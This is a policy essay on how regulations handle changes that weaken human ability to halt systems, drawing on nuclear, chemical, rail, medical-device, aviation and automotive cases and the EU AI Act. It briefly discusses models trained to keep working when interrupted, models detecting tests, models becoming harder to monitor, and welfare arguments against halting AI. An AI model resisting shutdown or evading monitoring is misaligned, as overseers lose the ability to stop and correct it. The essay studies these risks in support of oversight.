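Anyone who can halt a system can misuse that power. In November 2017 a Twitter customer-support worker, on his last day in the job, deactivated President Trump's account for 11 minutes. In January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to cut off most of the country during mass protests. A government could order a developer to shut down an AI system that its opponents use, or to change what the system tells them. Whether or not it was justified, the US directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 shows that governments can already affect a model's availability through its developer.

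A developer might respond by moving the override authority or by dividing it. If one trained clerk replaces another and can halt the system just as quickly and reliably, the company has only reassigned the override. Removing a hospital's stop button and keeping one at the developer's head office is different. The number of people who can halt the system may be the same, but the hospital now has to telephone somebody who can't see its patients and may have commercial reasons to keep the system running. Whether a transfer weakens override depends on whether the people at risk can still get the system halted as quickly as before.

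Requiring two people to agree protects against a single rogue employee, but how much it weakens override depends on how many people are available. If ten employees are each authorised to halt the payments agent, and each has an independent 50% chance of responding within a minute during the day, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one responds and a 98.9% chance that at least two do. Requiring two therefore makes little difference. At night, when each has only a 10% chance of responding, the figures are 65% and 26%, so the rule would block more than half of the halts that one person could have made.

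A company can often get the same protection while weakening override less. It could let any one of the ten pause the agent for an hour, but require a second person's approval to extend the pause, delete records or change the agent's instructions. A rogue employee could then cause only a short delay. The company could also log every halt and send the log to someone outside the team, which discourages abuse without slowing anyone down. If even a brief pause could be deadly, as on a power grid, requiring two people for any pause may be reasonable, provided the operator always has two on duty.

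Limits on a government's authority to override an AI system need a different kind of evidence. The developer should have to identify the abuse it fears and show that courts or published orders wouldn't be enough to prevent it. It should also say who could stop the system in a real emergency if the government couldn't. Otherwise, a developer could escape regulation by presenting its exclusive control as protection for the public.

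### Systems with interests of their own

Some philosophers think that overriding an AI system could one day wrong the system. If a system could suffer, or had aims that mattered morally, then halting, retraining or deleting it would need a reason, much as confining an animal does. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. It does not claim that any existing system is.

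There is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. A language model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence that it has any, because it was trained on writing by people who describe theirs, and its developer can train it to produce different ones. Even a system with interests wouldn't automatically have a right to keep running. People have a strong interest in their freedom, but public-health officials can still quarantine them to protect others.

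A developer that wanted to make a system harder to halt for the system's own sake would have to produce evidence that this particular system has interests and that halting it would harm them. It would also have to explain why pausing the system wouldn't avoid that harm. Unlike killing an animal, halting a program can be temporary, since an operator can save its state and restart it later. Concern for the system is therefore a better reason to keep a copy than to make it harder to stop. The developer also earns money while the system runs, so a decision-maker should want the evidence to come from someone with no financial interest in the system.

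## How other industries treat changes to safety controls

Companies that run nuclear plants, chemical plants and railways, or make medical devices, have to change their equipment after it enters service. Regulators let them make some changes on their own and require approval or independent review for others. Each of the rules below covers some changes that weaken human override, though none uses that term.

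### Nuclear plants: eight questions

An American nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it should withstand and the calculations showing that it would. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 determines when the operator may depart from that description without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The full text is in *Changes, tests, and experiments* on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

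The operator first has to decide whether its proposal counts as a change. It does if it affects a function that the report relies on, the way people perform or control that function, or the analysis showing that the function will work. The report's procedures include assumed staff actions and the time needed for them. Moving the control for an emergency valve to another building would therefore count, even if the valve stayed the same, because people would take longer to close it.

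NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a manual for the agency's inspectors, explains how operators screen proposed changes. Operators must fully evaluate any proposal that would harm a safety function, however small the harm and whatever the benefits. The payments update would need a full evaluation because it slows the halt. An unintended change, such as one caused by an error, needs the same review if the operator doesn't reverse it.

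If the proposal would alter the technical specifications in the plant's licence, the operator needs approval. Otherwise it must answer eight questions. Would the change:

1. make an accident that the report covers more than minimally more frequent?
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely?
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse?
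4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report doesn't cover?
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report doesn't cover?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material?
8. depart from the methods of calculation that the report uses to show that the plant is safe?

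If any answer is "yes", the operator must obtain a licence amendment before making the change. If every answer is "no", the operator can go ahead but must record its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The explanation should let another knowledgeable reviewer reach the same conclusion, so a checklist isn't enough.

#### What "more than minimal" means

The operator usually answers the first two questions by engineering judgement. An increase in the frequency of an accident is more than minimal only if the operator can discern it and attribute it to the change. For radiation doses there is a formula. Let D be the dose that the operator currently calculates for an accident, L the legal limit and G the NRC's stricter guideline for that accident. The operator can raise the dose to D′ without approval if

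D′ ≤ D + 0.1(L − D) and D′ ≤ G.

A single change may raise the dose by at most a tenth of the gap between the present dose and the limit. In the NRC's examples, the limit for a fuel-handling accident is 300 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the guideline is 75. A plant at 50 rem may go to 70, because the increase of 20 is below the permitted 25. A plant at 25 rem may not go to 65, because the permitted increase is only 27.5. At 65 rem, the second plant would still be safer than the first at 70, but it would have lost more of its original protection.

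The formula allows gradual losses, because D includes the effects of earlier changes. The plant at 25 rem could make one change that raised the dose to 52.5, and later an unrelated one that raised it to 75, without asking the NRC about either. The guideline would then prevent any further increase. The plant couldn't split a single change in two, because operators have to evaluate linked parts together. In a 1999 letter that the NRC published, an advisory committee wrote that the 10% figure lacked sufficient justification. It also wanted a clearer account of how the agency would manage incremental changes.

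The allowance for minimal increases was new that year. Operators had previously needed approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question", which could include even a trivial increase in risk. According to NRC (1999), the agency's staff had proposed dropping the term and allowing minimal increases.

The rule can also let an operator give up a safety margin. In another NRC example, tests show that a plant's backup pumps deliver 500 gallons of water a minute instead of the 700 in the safety report. The operator's analysis shows that 500 is enough to keep every barrier within its limits. If no other requirement calls for approval, the operator can correct the report and keep the weaker pumps. A newer rule for commercial reactors, 10 CFR 53.1550, might be stricter about such losses. The copy on CustomsMobile includes a test for "more than a minimal decrease in defense in depth"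 (defense in depth means having several independent layers of protection).

#### Benefits don't count

At this stage, the operator only has to establish whether the NRC needs to review a change. It can't answer the eight questions by pointing to the change's benefits, even if they include safety gains. If a change makes an accident less harmful but more likely, for example, the operator still has to apply for approval. The operator's burden of proof is fairly light. It doesn't have to prove that a change creates no new type of accident, and needs to apply only if someone could reasonably conclude that it does.

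### Chemical plants: a record of every change

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, relies much more on the employer. Paragraph (l) of its rule for plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers "management of change". It requires the employer to have written procedures that settle five matters before any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or ways of working.

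Suppose a plant has to take one of its two emergency stop buttons out of use during building work. Its file would cover:

- the technical basis for the change (the wall that holds the button has to come down)
- the effect on safety and health (workers at that end of the plant will need 90 seconds to reach a button instead of 10)
- changes to operating procedures (somebody with a radio will stand beside the other button)
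- the time needed (1 to 30 June)
- who has to authorise it (the plant manager and the head of safety)

The employer must tell affected workers about the change and train them before restarting that part of the plant. It must also update its written instructions, which have to specify when an emergency shutdown is necessary and assign the shutdown to qualified operators. If the employer changes who may stop the process, it therefore has to revise the instructions too.

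The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which is one that satisfies the design specification. Swapping a worn valve for an identical one needs no file. But the rule can also apply to changes that involve no equipment. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, discusses a 2009 OSHA memorandum on when employers must also analyse mergers, staffing changes and budget revisions. A hospital that loses the staff who could plan its shifts by hand would be making this kind of staffing change.

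OSHA doesn't have to approve the file, and the paragraph sets no maximum risk. The employer could record that workers will need 80 more seconds to reach a stop button, decide this is acceptable and go ahead. The employer therefore has a burden of production but doesn't have to persuade anyone outside the company in advance. Two other duties make up for some of this. The employer has to review its whole hazard analysis for the plant at least every five years, which may reveal losses that built up through many small changes. It also has to give workers and their representatives access to that analysis, so the people who depend on the button can check what the company assumed about it.

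### Railways: can anyone monitor the change and undo it?

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, as amended in 2015, covers technical, operational and organisational changes to railways. The company that wants to make the change, called the proposer, decides whether it affects safety. If it does, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is "significant", unless the country has its own rule for deciding this.

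The proposer must consider six criteria. Three are the worst credible result if the system fails, how new the change is to the industry and to the company, and how complex the change is. Two more are whether the proposer could monitor the changed system throughout its life and intervene when necessary, and whether it could return to the old system. The last, "additionality", covers recent safety-related changes that the proposer judged insignificant at the time, so ten small changes to a signalling system could make the eleventh significant.

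The regulation doesn't specify how much each criterion should count, so two railways could reach different conclusions about the same change. Publishing an AI model's weights would look much more significant by these criteria than the payments update, because the developer couldn't monitor or recall the copies.

If the change isn't significant, the proposer only has to document why it isn't. If it is significant, the proposer must identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. It can do this by following a recognised code of practice, by showing that the new system is at least as safe as a similar one already proven in use, or by estimating the risk directly. An independent assessor then reviews the work. The proposer usually appoints the assessor, which can be part of the same company if it is independent enough. The assessor can't dictate which of the three methods the proposer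 uses, and the proposer may reject the assessor's conclusions if it explains why in writing. The proposer must also declare in writing that it has controlled all the identified risks to an acceptable level.

For some changes, such as those to vehicles that need authorisation, the national safety authority must accept this declaration and can request further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. The burden therefore starts with the railway and moves to the regulator once the railway has completed the process, as with a rebuttable presumption. This works well only if the assessor is good, because the regulator may need further checks to find the risk that would allow it to request them.

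### Medical devices: approval in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the rule that deals most directly with AI. A manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the FDA for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can be such a change, and a manufacturer may want to retrain several times a year. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, which lets the manufacturer make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each.

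FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, including the results that a new version must achieve. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. The 2025 version of the guidance, which is current, keeps this structure. The guidance isn't binding, but the underlying law is.

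Suppose a company sells software that flags brain scans showing a possible stroke so that a radiologist reads them first. Its plan allows it to retrain the software every three months to work with two more types of scanner. The company can release each new version without another submission as long as it misses no more than 5% of strokes on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data.

According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a manufacturer needs a new submission if a change isn't in the plan or can't meet the plan's methods and criteria. If the stroke company wanted the software to remove apparently healthy scans from the radiologist's queue, she could no longer overrule it on those scans. A plan for retraining on new scanners wouldn't cover that change, however accurate the software had become.

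Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the law also requires them to compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. This means that if the older device gets slightly worse with each change, the standard for the new one doesn't fall.

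### The four rules compared

| | Trigger for closer review | Who decides | What the company must show | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | A "yes" to any of the eight questions, or a change to the technical specifications | The operator decides whether it needs approval, and the NRC decides whether to grant it | That the plant would remain acceptably safe | The change waits for approval |
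| US chemical plants | Any covered change except a replacement in kind | The employer | The reason for the change, its effect on safety, new procedures, timing and authorisation | The change waits until the employer has settled these matters, and restart waits for training |
| EU railways | A significant change under the six criteria | The proposer, after an independent assessment | That it has controlled every identified risk to an acceptable level | The change waits for the assessment and the written declaration |
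| US medical devices that use AI | A significant change outside an authorised plan | The FDA | That the changed device is safe and effective | The authorised version can stay in use, and changes within the plan can go ahead |

In every row, the company that wants the change judges it first. Regulators have little choice, because they couldn't examine every new valve or line of code. But a company that misjudges a change, or doesn't tell the right people about it, may avoid closer review. The next three cases show how changes to a machine can leave people less able to stop it in time.

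### The Therac-25: replacing interlocks with software

The Therac-25 was a radiation-therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that prevent the beam from firing when the machine is set up wrongly. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it reused from older models. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. The computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the fullest account in 1993, based on FDA documents, lawsuits and internal papers.

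The machine could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target in front of the patient. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within about eight seconds. The software registered only part of the correction, so it moved the target out of the way but left the beam at X-ray strength.

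The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which meant nothing to the operator. She could resume treatment by pressing one key, and since the machine often paused for trivial reasons, she did. The patient received a second overdose. He was trying to get up from the table, but the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she couldn't see or hear him. He died about five months later.

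An interlock acts without anyone's decision, so it isn't a form of human override. But removing the interlocks made patients' safety depend much more on an operator who could stop the machine and had no way of knowing that she should. The Therac-20 had the same software fault, but its hardware still prevented the overdose, so the fault only blew fuses.

AECL did produce evidence of safety, but it was poor. Its 1983 analysis left out programming errors, yet put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. After an accident in Ontario in July 1985, the company couldn't reproduce the fault. It guessed that a switch was to blame, modified it, and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The Tyler accidents happened the next year. AECL could have met a rule that only required a risk estimate by submitting either number. In 1987 it agreed to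 corrections that included independent hardware protection.

### The 737 MAX: a function that grew after its assessment

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which altered how the aircraft handled near a stall. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS could move this part by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and would act only if sensors detected both a steep angle to the oncoming air and high g-forces, a combination that was unlikely in ordinary flight.

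In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original figure. A faulty reading from one sensor could now activate MCAS. The US transportation department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing hadn't submitted certification documents describing this change. Flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew of it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the inspector general they hadn't known about it.

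That same month, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The assessment therefore relied on pilots to override a system they knew nothing about.

#### What happened to the pilots' controls

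The MAX also made the override harder to use. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped any automatic tail movement that pushed the nose down. MCAS bypassed this protection. Pilots could still counter MCAS with thumb switches, but it could start again five seconds after they released them.

Pilots could also cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. Earlier 737s had one switch that disabled only the automatic commands and left the thumb switches working. On the MAX, either cutoff switch disabled both the automatic commands and the thumb switches. Pilots then had to move the tail by turning a wheel by hand. At high speed, this could take more strength than they had.

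In October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people. The FAA then reminded crews of the existing cutoff procedure. In December it estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more MAX aircraft could crash over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing the same fault did use the cutoff switches. They couldn't turn the manual trim wheel, so they restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

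The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020 with software that compares readings from two sensors and acts only once each time it detects a steep angle. The software also can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the control column.

#### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of large airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it works and how it could fail. They must also report later design changes that would materially alter what they have already submitted. This second duty addresses the MCAS problem, in which the original description of the system had become badly out of date.

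The Act also restricts how much certification the FAA may leave to a manufacturer's own employees. Before delegating certification of a novel feature whose failure could be catastrophic, the agency must check the assumptions about how people will respond. Congress mainly made sure that the FAA would learn when a system can act without the pilot and would examine the human part of the safety argument. It didn't forbid such systems or require manufacturers to show that their benefits outweigh a loss of pilot control.

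### Tesla: an order to explain fewer prompts

Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver has to supervise and be ready to take over. To check that drivers were paying attention, the software prompted them to apply light pressure to the steering wheel. In 2023 a software researcher found a hidden setting that turned these prompts off, and people began to call it "Elon mode" after Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk.

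That July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, sent Tesla a special order about a configuration that let drivers use Autopilot for long periods without a prompt. The agency was concerned that the configuration could make drivers less attentive. Among other things, it asked how many vehicles had the setting and why Tesla had introduced it, and it threatened fines of more than $26,000 a day if the company didn't answer. Tesla replied, but NHTSA treated the reply as confidential, so the public doesn't know how the company justified the change.

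The brake pedal and steering wheel worked as well as before, but the driver, like the Therac-25 operator, might not notice the danger in time to act. The order placed a burden of production on Tesla only after the setting was in cars, and the company could leave it there while the agency considered the answer.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles to add stronger warnings and checks through a software update. NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation the following April, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It immediately opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued and drivers could easily reverse part of the remedy.

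Tesla has since reduced the prompts again. In 2024 it began using a camera inside the car, instead of pressure on the wheel, to monitor drivers who use its more advanced Full Self-Driving software. This weakens override if drivers are less ready to intervene than they were with the old prompts, which only a comparison of their reactions could show. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million vehicles after reports that this software had broken traffic laws, for example by driving through red lights. NHTSA is examining, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning to step in.

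### Where the comparison with AI fails

All four rules depend on a description of what the system should do. A nuclear operator's safety report lists the accidents it covers, so the operator can check whether a change creates one that isn't listed. The developer of an AI agent can list its tools and permissions, but not everything the model might do with them. This also makes the exemption for replacements in kind hard to apply to AI. A new pump that meets the specification will move water much as the old one did. A retrained model that accepts the same inputs and passes the same tests may still handle an unusual invoice differently, because the tests don't fully specify its behaviour.

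AI behaviour is also much harder to test to the standards that these industries use. The EU railway regulation defines a failure as "highly improbable" if it happens no more than once in a billion operating hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the test to 34 years, but by then the developer would have replaced the model many times. Railway engineers avoid this problem by calculating a system's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts and how they fit together. No one can yet do a comparable calculation for the billions of numbers in a large model. Even the feasible tests are less reliable when a model can detect that it is being tested.

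Engineers can often change one part of a plant without changing the rest, which is why the NRC has operators evaluate unrelated changes separately. Retraining adjusts a model's parameters together, so training it to read invoices better may also affect how it responds to an order to stop. A plant may have three pumps in case one fails, but three copies of a model share any new fault and may all make the same mistake. The nuclear industry already worries about this problem in digital controls, and NRC guidance refers operators to special methods for judging whether a software fault could disable several safety systems at once.

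The approvals also cover known uses. The FDA authorises a device for an intended use, and a European railway can rely on an earlier assessment only if it will use the system under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions. A general-purpose AI model may pay suppliers in one company and plan hospital shifts in another. Showing that a slower halt is harmless when the model pays suppliers does little to show that it is harmless when the model plans hospital shifts.

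Responsibility is also divided differently in AI. A nuclear operator or chemical company changes its own plant, and its staff can inspect the result. An AI developer can change a system that runs inside thousands of other organisations, as Tesla can with cars its customers already own. If the developer updates the system every week, a report every 24 months would cover about 104 updates.

These differences matter more for the model itself than for the systems around it. The payments developer can measure how long a halt takes when it works by revoking credentials, much as a plant can measure how long a valve takes to close. But if the halt depends on the model's compliance, the developer has to test behaviour that it can't fully specify.

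## What laws and company policies now require when an AI system is changed

Under the main AI laws, a change that weakens human override has legal consequences only if it also breaks a safety requirement, injures someone or contradicts a document the developer has published. The EU AI Act has the most detailed requirement on override.

### Override in the EU AI Act

The Act's strictest rules apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of what they are for, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who can get a loan. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the "provider", which is usually the developer.

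The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current rule on human oversight. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

The article sets no time limit for halting a system. It requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider can either build them into the system or tell the deployer what to set up. A halt that takes 4 minutes might comply if the system spends that time finishing bank transfers safely, while an instant halt that leaves transfers half done might not. A regulator that objected to the 4 minutes would have to argue from the risks of that particular system.

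### When a change needs a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Article 43(4), on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with its current deployer.

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change is substantial if the initial conformity assessment didn't foresee or plan it, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*).

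Suppose an agent decides who can borrow money and then pays out the loans. Its developer releases an update that, like the payments update, increases the time needed to halt the agent from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The agent's purpose hasn't changed, so the question is whether the update affects compliance. If an update affects compliance only when the agent no longer complies, the developer can argue that this one doesn't, because a 4-minute halt still satisfies Article 14. If it is enough to alter something on which compliance depended, the slower halt clearly affects compliance.

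The second reading has better support. The explanatory passage of the Act on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page covers any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Knowing that a product has a new operating system isn't enough to tell whether it has become worse, so part of the new assessment's purpose must be to find out. Routing an agent's work through several new services is a similar change in architecture.

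Schnurr lists changes to safeguards and human oversight arrangements among those that could affect compliance. But he wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, and suggests asking whether a change "significantly" affects performance. That test would leave plenty of room to argue about whether slowing a system's halt from 5 seconds to 8 counts. His paper belongs to a think-tank series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in the rule being read narrowly.

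If the update is a substantial modification, the developer has to show that the new version meets Article 14. It doesn't have to show that faster loans justify a slower halt, or that it couldn't have made loans faster without slowing the halt. Schnurr notes that the Commission's general guide to product rules lets a manufacturer skip tests of anything the modification didn't affect, so the developer may not need to repeat much of its earlier work.

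The developer usually reviews this case itself. For most of the listed uses, including credit, Article 43 requires only an internal assessment. The developer must keep the documentation and demonstrate compliance if a national authority makes a reasoned request. An authority that suspects a risk can investigate and order changes, but the developer doesn't need its approval to release the update. AI systems in medical devices, however, usually get an outside assessment.

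#### Changes that the developer planned

The definition exempts changes that the provider foresaw in the initial assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use are likewise not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

This resembles the American arrangement for AI medical devices, except that the FDA must approve the plan. Schnurr points out that European providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, which affects how much reassessment they need later. The loan agent's developer could initially assess it assuming that a halt might take up to 5 minutes. A later slowdown from 5 seconds to 4 minutes might then count as planned. The developer would have had to conclude that 5 minutes complied with Article 14, but nobody outside the company would necessarily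 have checked.

Small updates can also add up to a substantial modification even if none of them is substantial alone. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office could require periodic checks for this, though he warns that they would add to developers' work. To catch a gradual weakening of human override, each check would have to compare the current system with the first version assessed.

An update to one AI system can weaken human override of another that hasn't changed. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system now receives scores unlike those its developer tested it on. If the alarms come later as a result, nurses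 have less time to step in, even though neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

#### When somebody else makes the change

Under Article 25, another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a company can also become a provider by putting its own brand on a high-risk system or by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. A bank that changed the loan agent so that its staff could no longer halt it would therefore have to assess the changed agent itself.

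The original developer must give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the developer clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. But Schnurr finds no direct duty on the bank to tell the original developer about the modification, and little in the Act about how companies should notify each other of changes. A high-risk system's instructions must describe its oversight measures, so a bank that reads the revised instructions may learn from them that the system now takes longer to halt.

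Changes that a deployer makes through settings the developer provides, without touching the system's code or training data, are harder to classify. In Schnurr's example, an employer lowers the score that a job applicant needs to be shortlisted. Similarly, a bank might raise the loan size above which the agent asks for approval. Schnurr thinks the Commission should clarify whether such a change can be a substantial modification.

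Developers also often test a new version on randomly chosen users. The Act exempts much research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A separate procedure for testing high-risk systems in those conditions requires a plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. Schnurr notes that a trial within an existing service could count either as research or as deployment of the modified system. This uncertainty is unfortunate because a small trial is often the best way to find out how much an update has weakened human override.

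### Later dates and older systems

The high-risk rules don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, they will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, delays of sixteen and twelve months. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

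Systems already on sale may stay outside the rules for much longer. The amended text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* page covers a high-risk system released before the relevant date only if its design later undergoes "significant changes". A recital equates these with substantial modifications. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

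The timing of a change that weakens override could therefore matter more than its size. If the loan agent's developer makes it slower to halt in November 2027, the Act requires no assessment, and the agent can stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The same update in January 2028 could bring the agent under those rules. A developer planning to weaken override therefore has a reason to do so early. A developer whose system has a poor stop control might also hesitate to redesign it, since a major improvement could bring the system under the rules too.

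The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification (Future of Life Institute, *Article 96*). Schnurr described them as forthcoming in June 2026. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and they aren't binding.

Part of that draft could still help with updates to agents. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the draft would treat linked AI systems as one system if their combined purpose is high-risk. A developer then couldn't avoid the rules by spreading an agent's work across several services and describing each one separately. Schnurr also sees a useful model in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The test in that guidance is whether a software update brings new or greater risks that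 the original assessment didn't anticipate. A halt that misses 6% of pending payments would be a good example of such a risk.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no single intended purpose to be assessed against. The Act has separate rules for these models and places the strictest duties on the most capable ones, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other suitable means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include demanding information and recalling models.

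One of the risks in the Code is loss of control, which includes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must send the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training or access to new tools, has materially undermined that justification.

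If a deliberate change to the model prompts the update, the company must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Normally, it must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, which may reveal losses that no single change made obvious.

This comes closer than anything in the high-risk rules to making developers justify changes that weaken human override. If retraining made a leading model more likely to ignore orders to stop, the developer would have to reconsider before release whether the risk was acceptable, and give its reasons to a regulator. But the developer itself judges whether a change has undermined the earlier justification. The risk must also be systemic, so an update could make many ordinary agents slower to halt without requiring a new report. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) limits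 the safety chapter to providers of these leading models and doesn't extend it to AI systems as such.

The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for risk internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and providing assurance. If a developer applied these roles to shutdown, one person would have to accept responsibility for weakening the shutdown mechanism, and someone else would have to check that decision.

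#### Changes by other companies

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model becomes a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and its obligations then cover only the modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is high so that most companies that adapt a model avoid these obligations.

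The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the change weakens human override. If a model took 30 million processor-hours to train, a company might use only 10,000 more to train it to keep working when somebody interrupts it. That is about 0.03% of the original computing power, too little for the company to acquire duties as a model provider, no matter how badly the model then responded to being halted. The company could still have duties if it used the modified model in a high-risk system.

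#### Questions after the fact

The Commission has begun to question developers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If they are, overseers may notice problems later, even if the stop button hasn't changed. The companies have to produce evidence after the systems are in use, as Tesla had to under the American order about its steering-wheel prompts.

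Uuk also describes an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check developers' claims, such as evaluation results. This could mean that the EU repeats a developer's shutdown tests instead of reading its summary of them.

### Liability for a harmful update

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies after somebody has suffered harm. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care.

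Manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they first sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that weakens a stop function after the sale therefore can't defend itself by showing that the function worked when the product was sold.

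Suppose an update to a home-care robot slows its stop button's response from half a second to 3 seconds, and the robot crushes a man's hand after his wife presses the button. He has to prove that the robot was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Once he presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the button.

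The court must presume that the robot was defective if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury. Once the man has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused his injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

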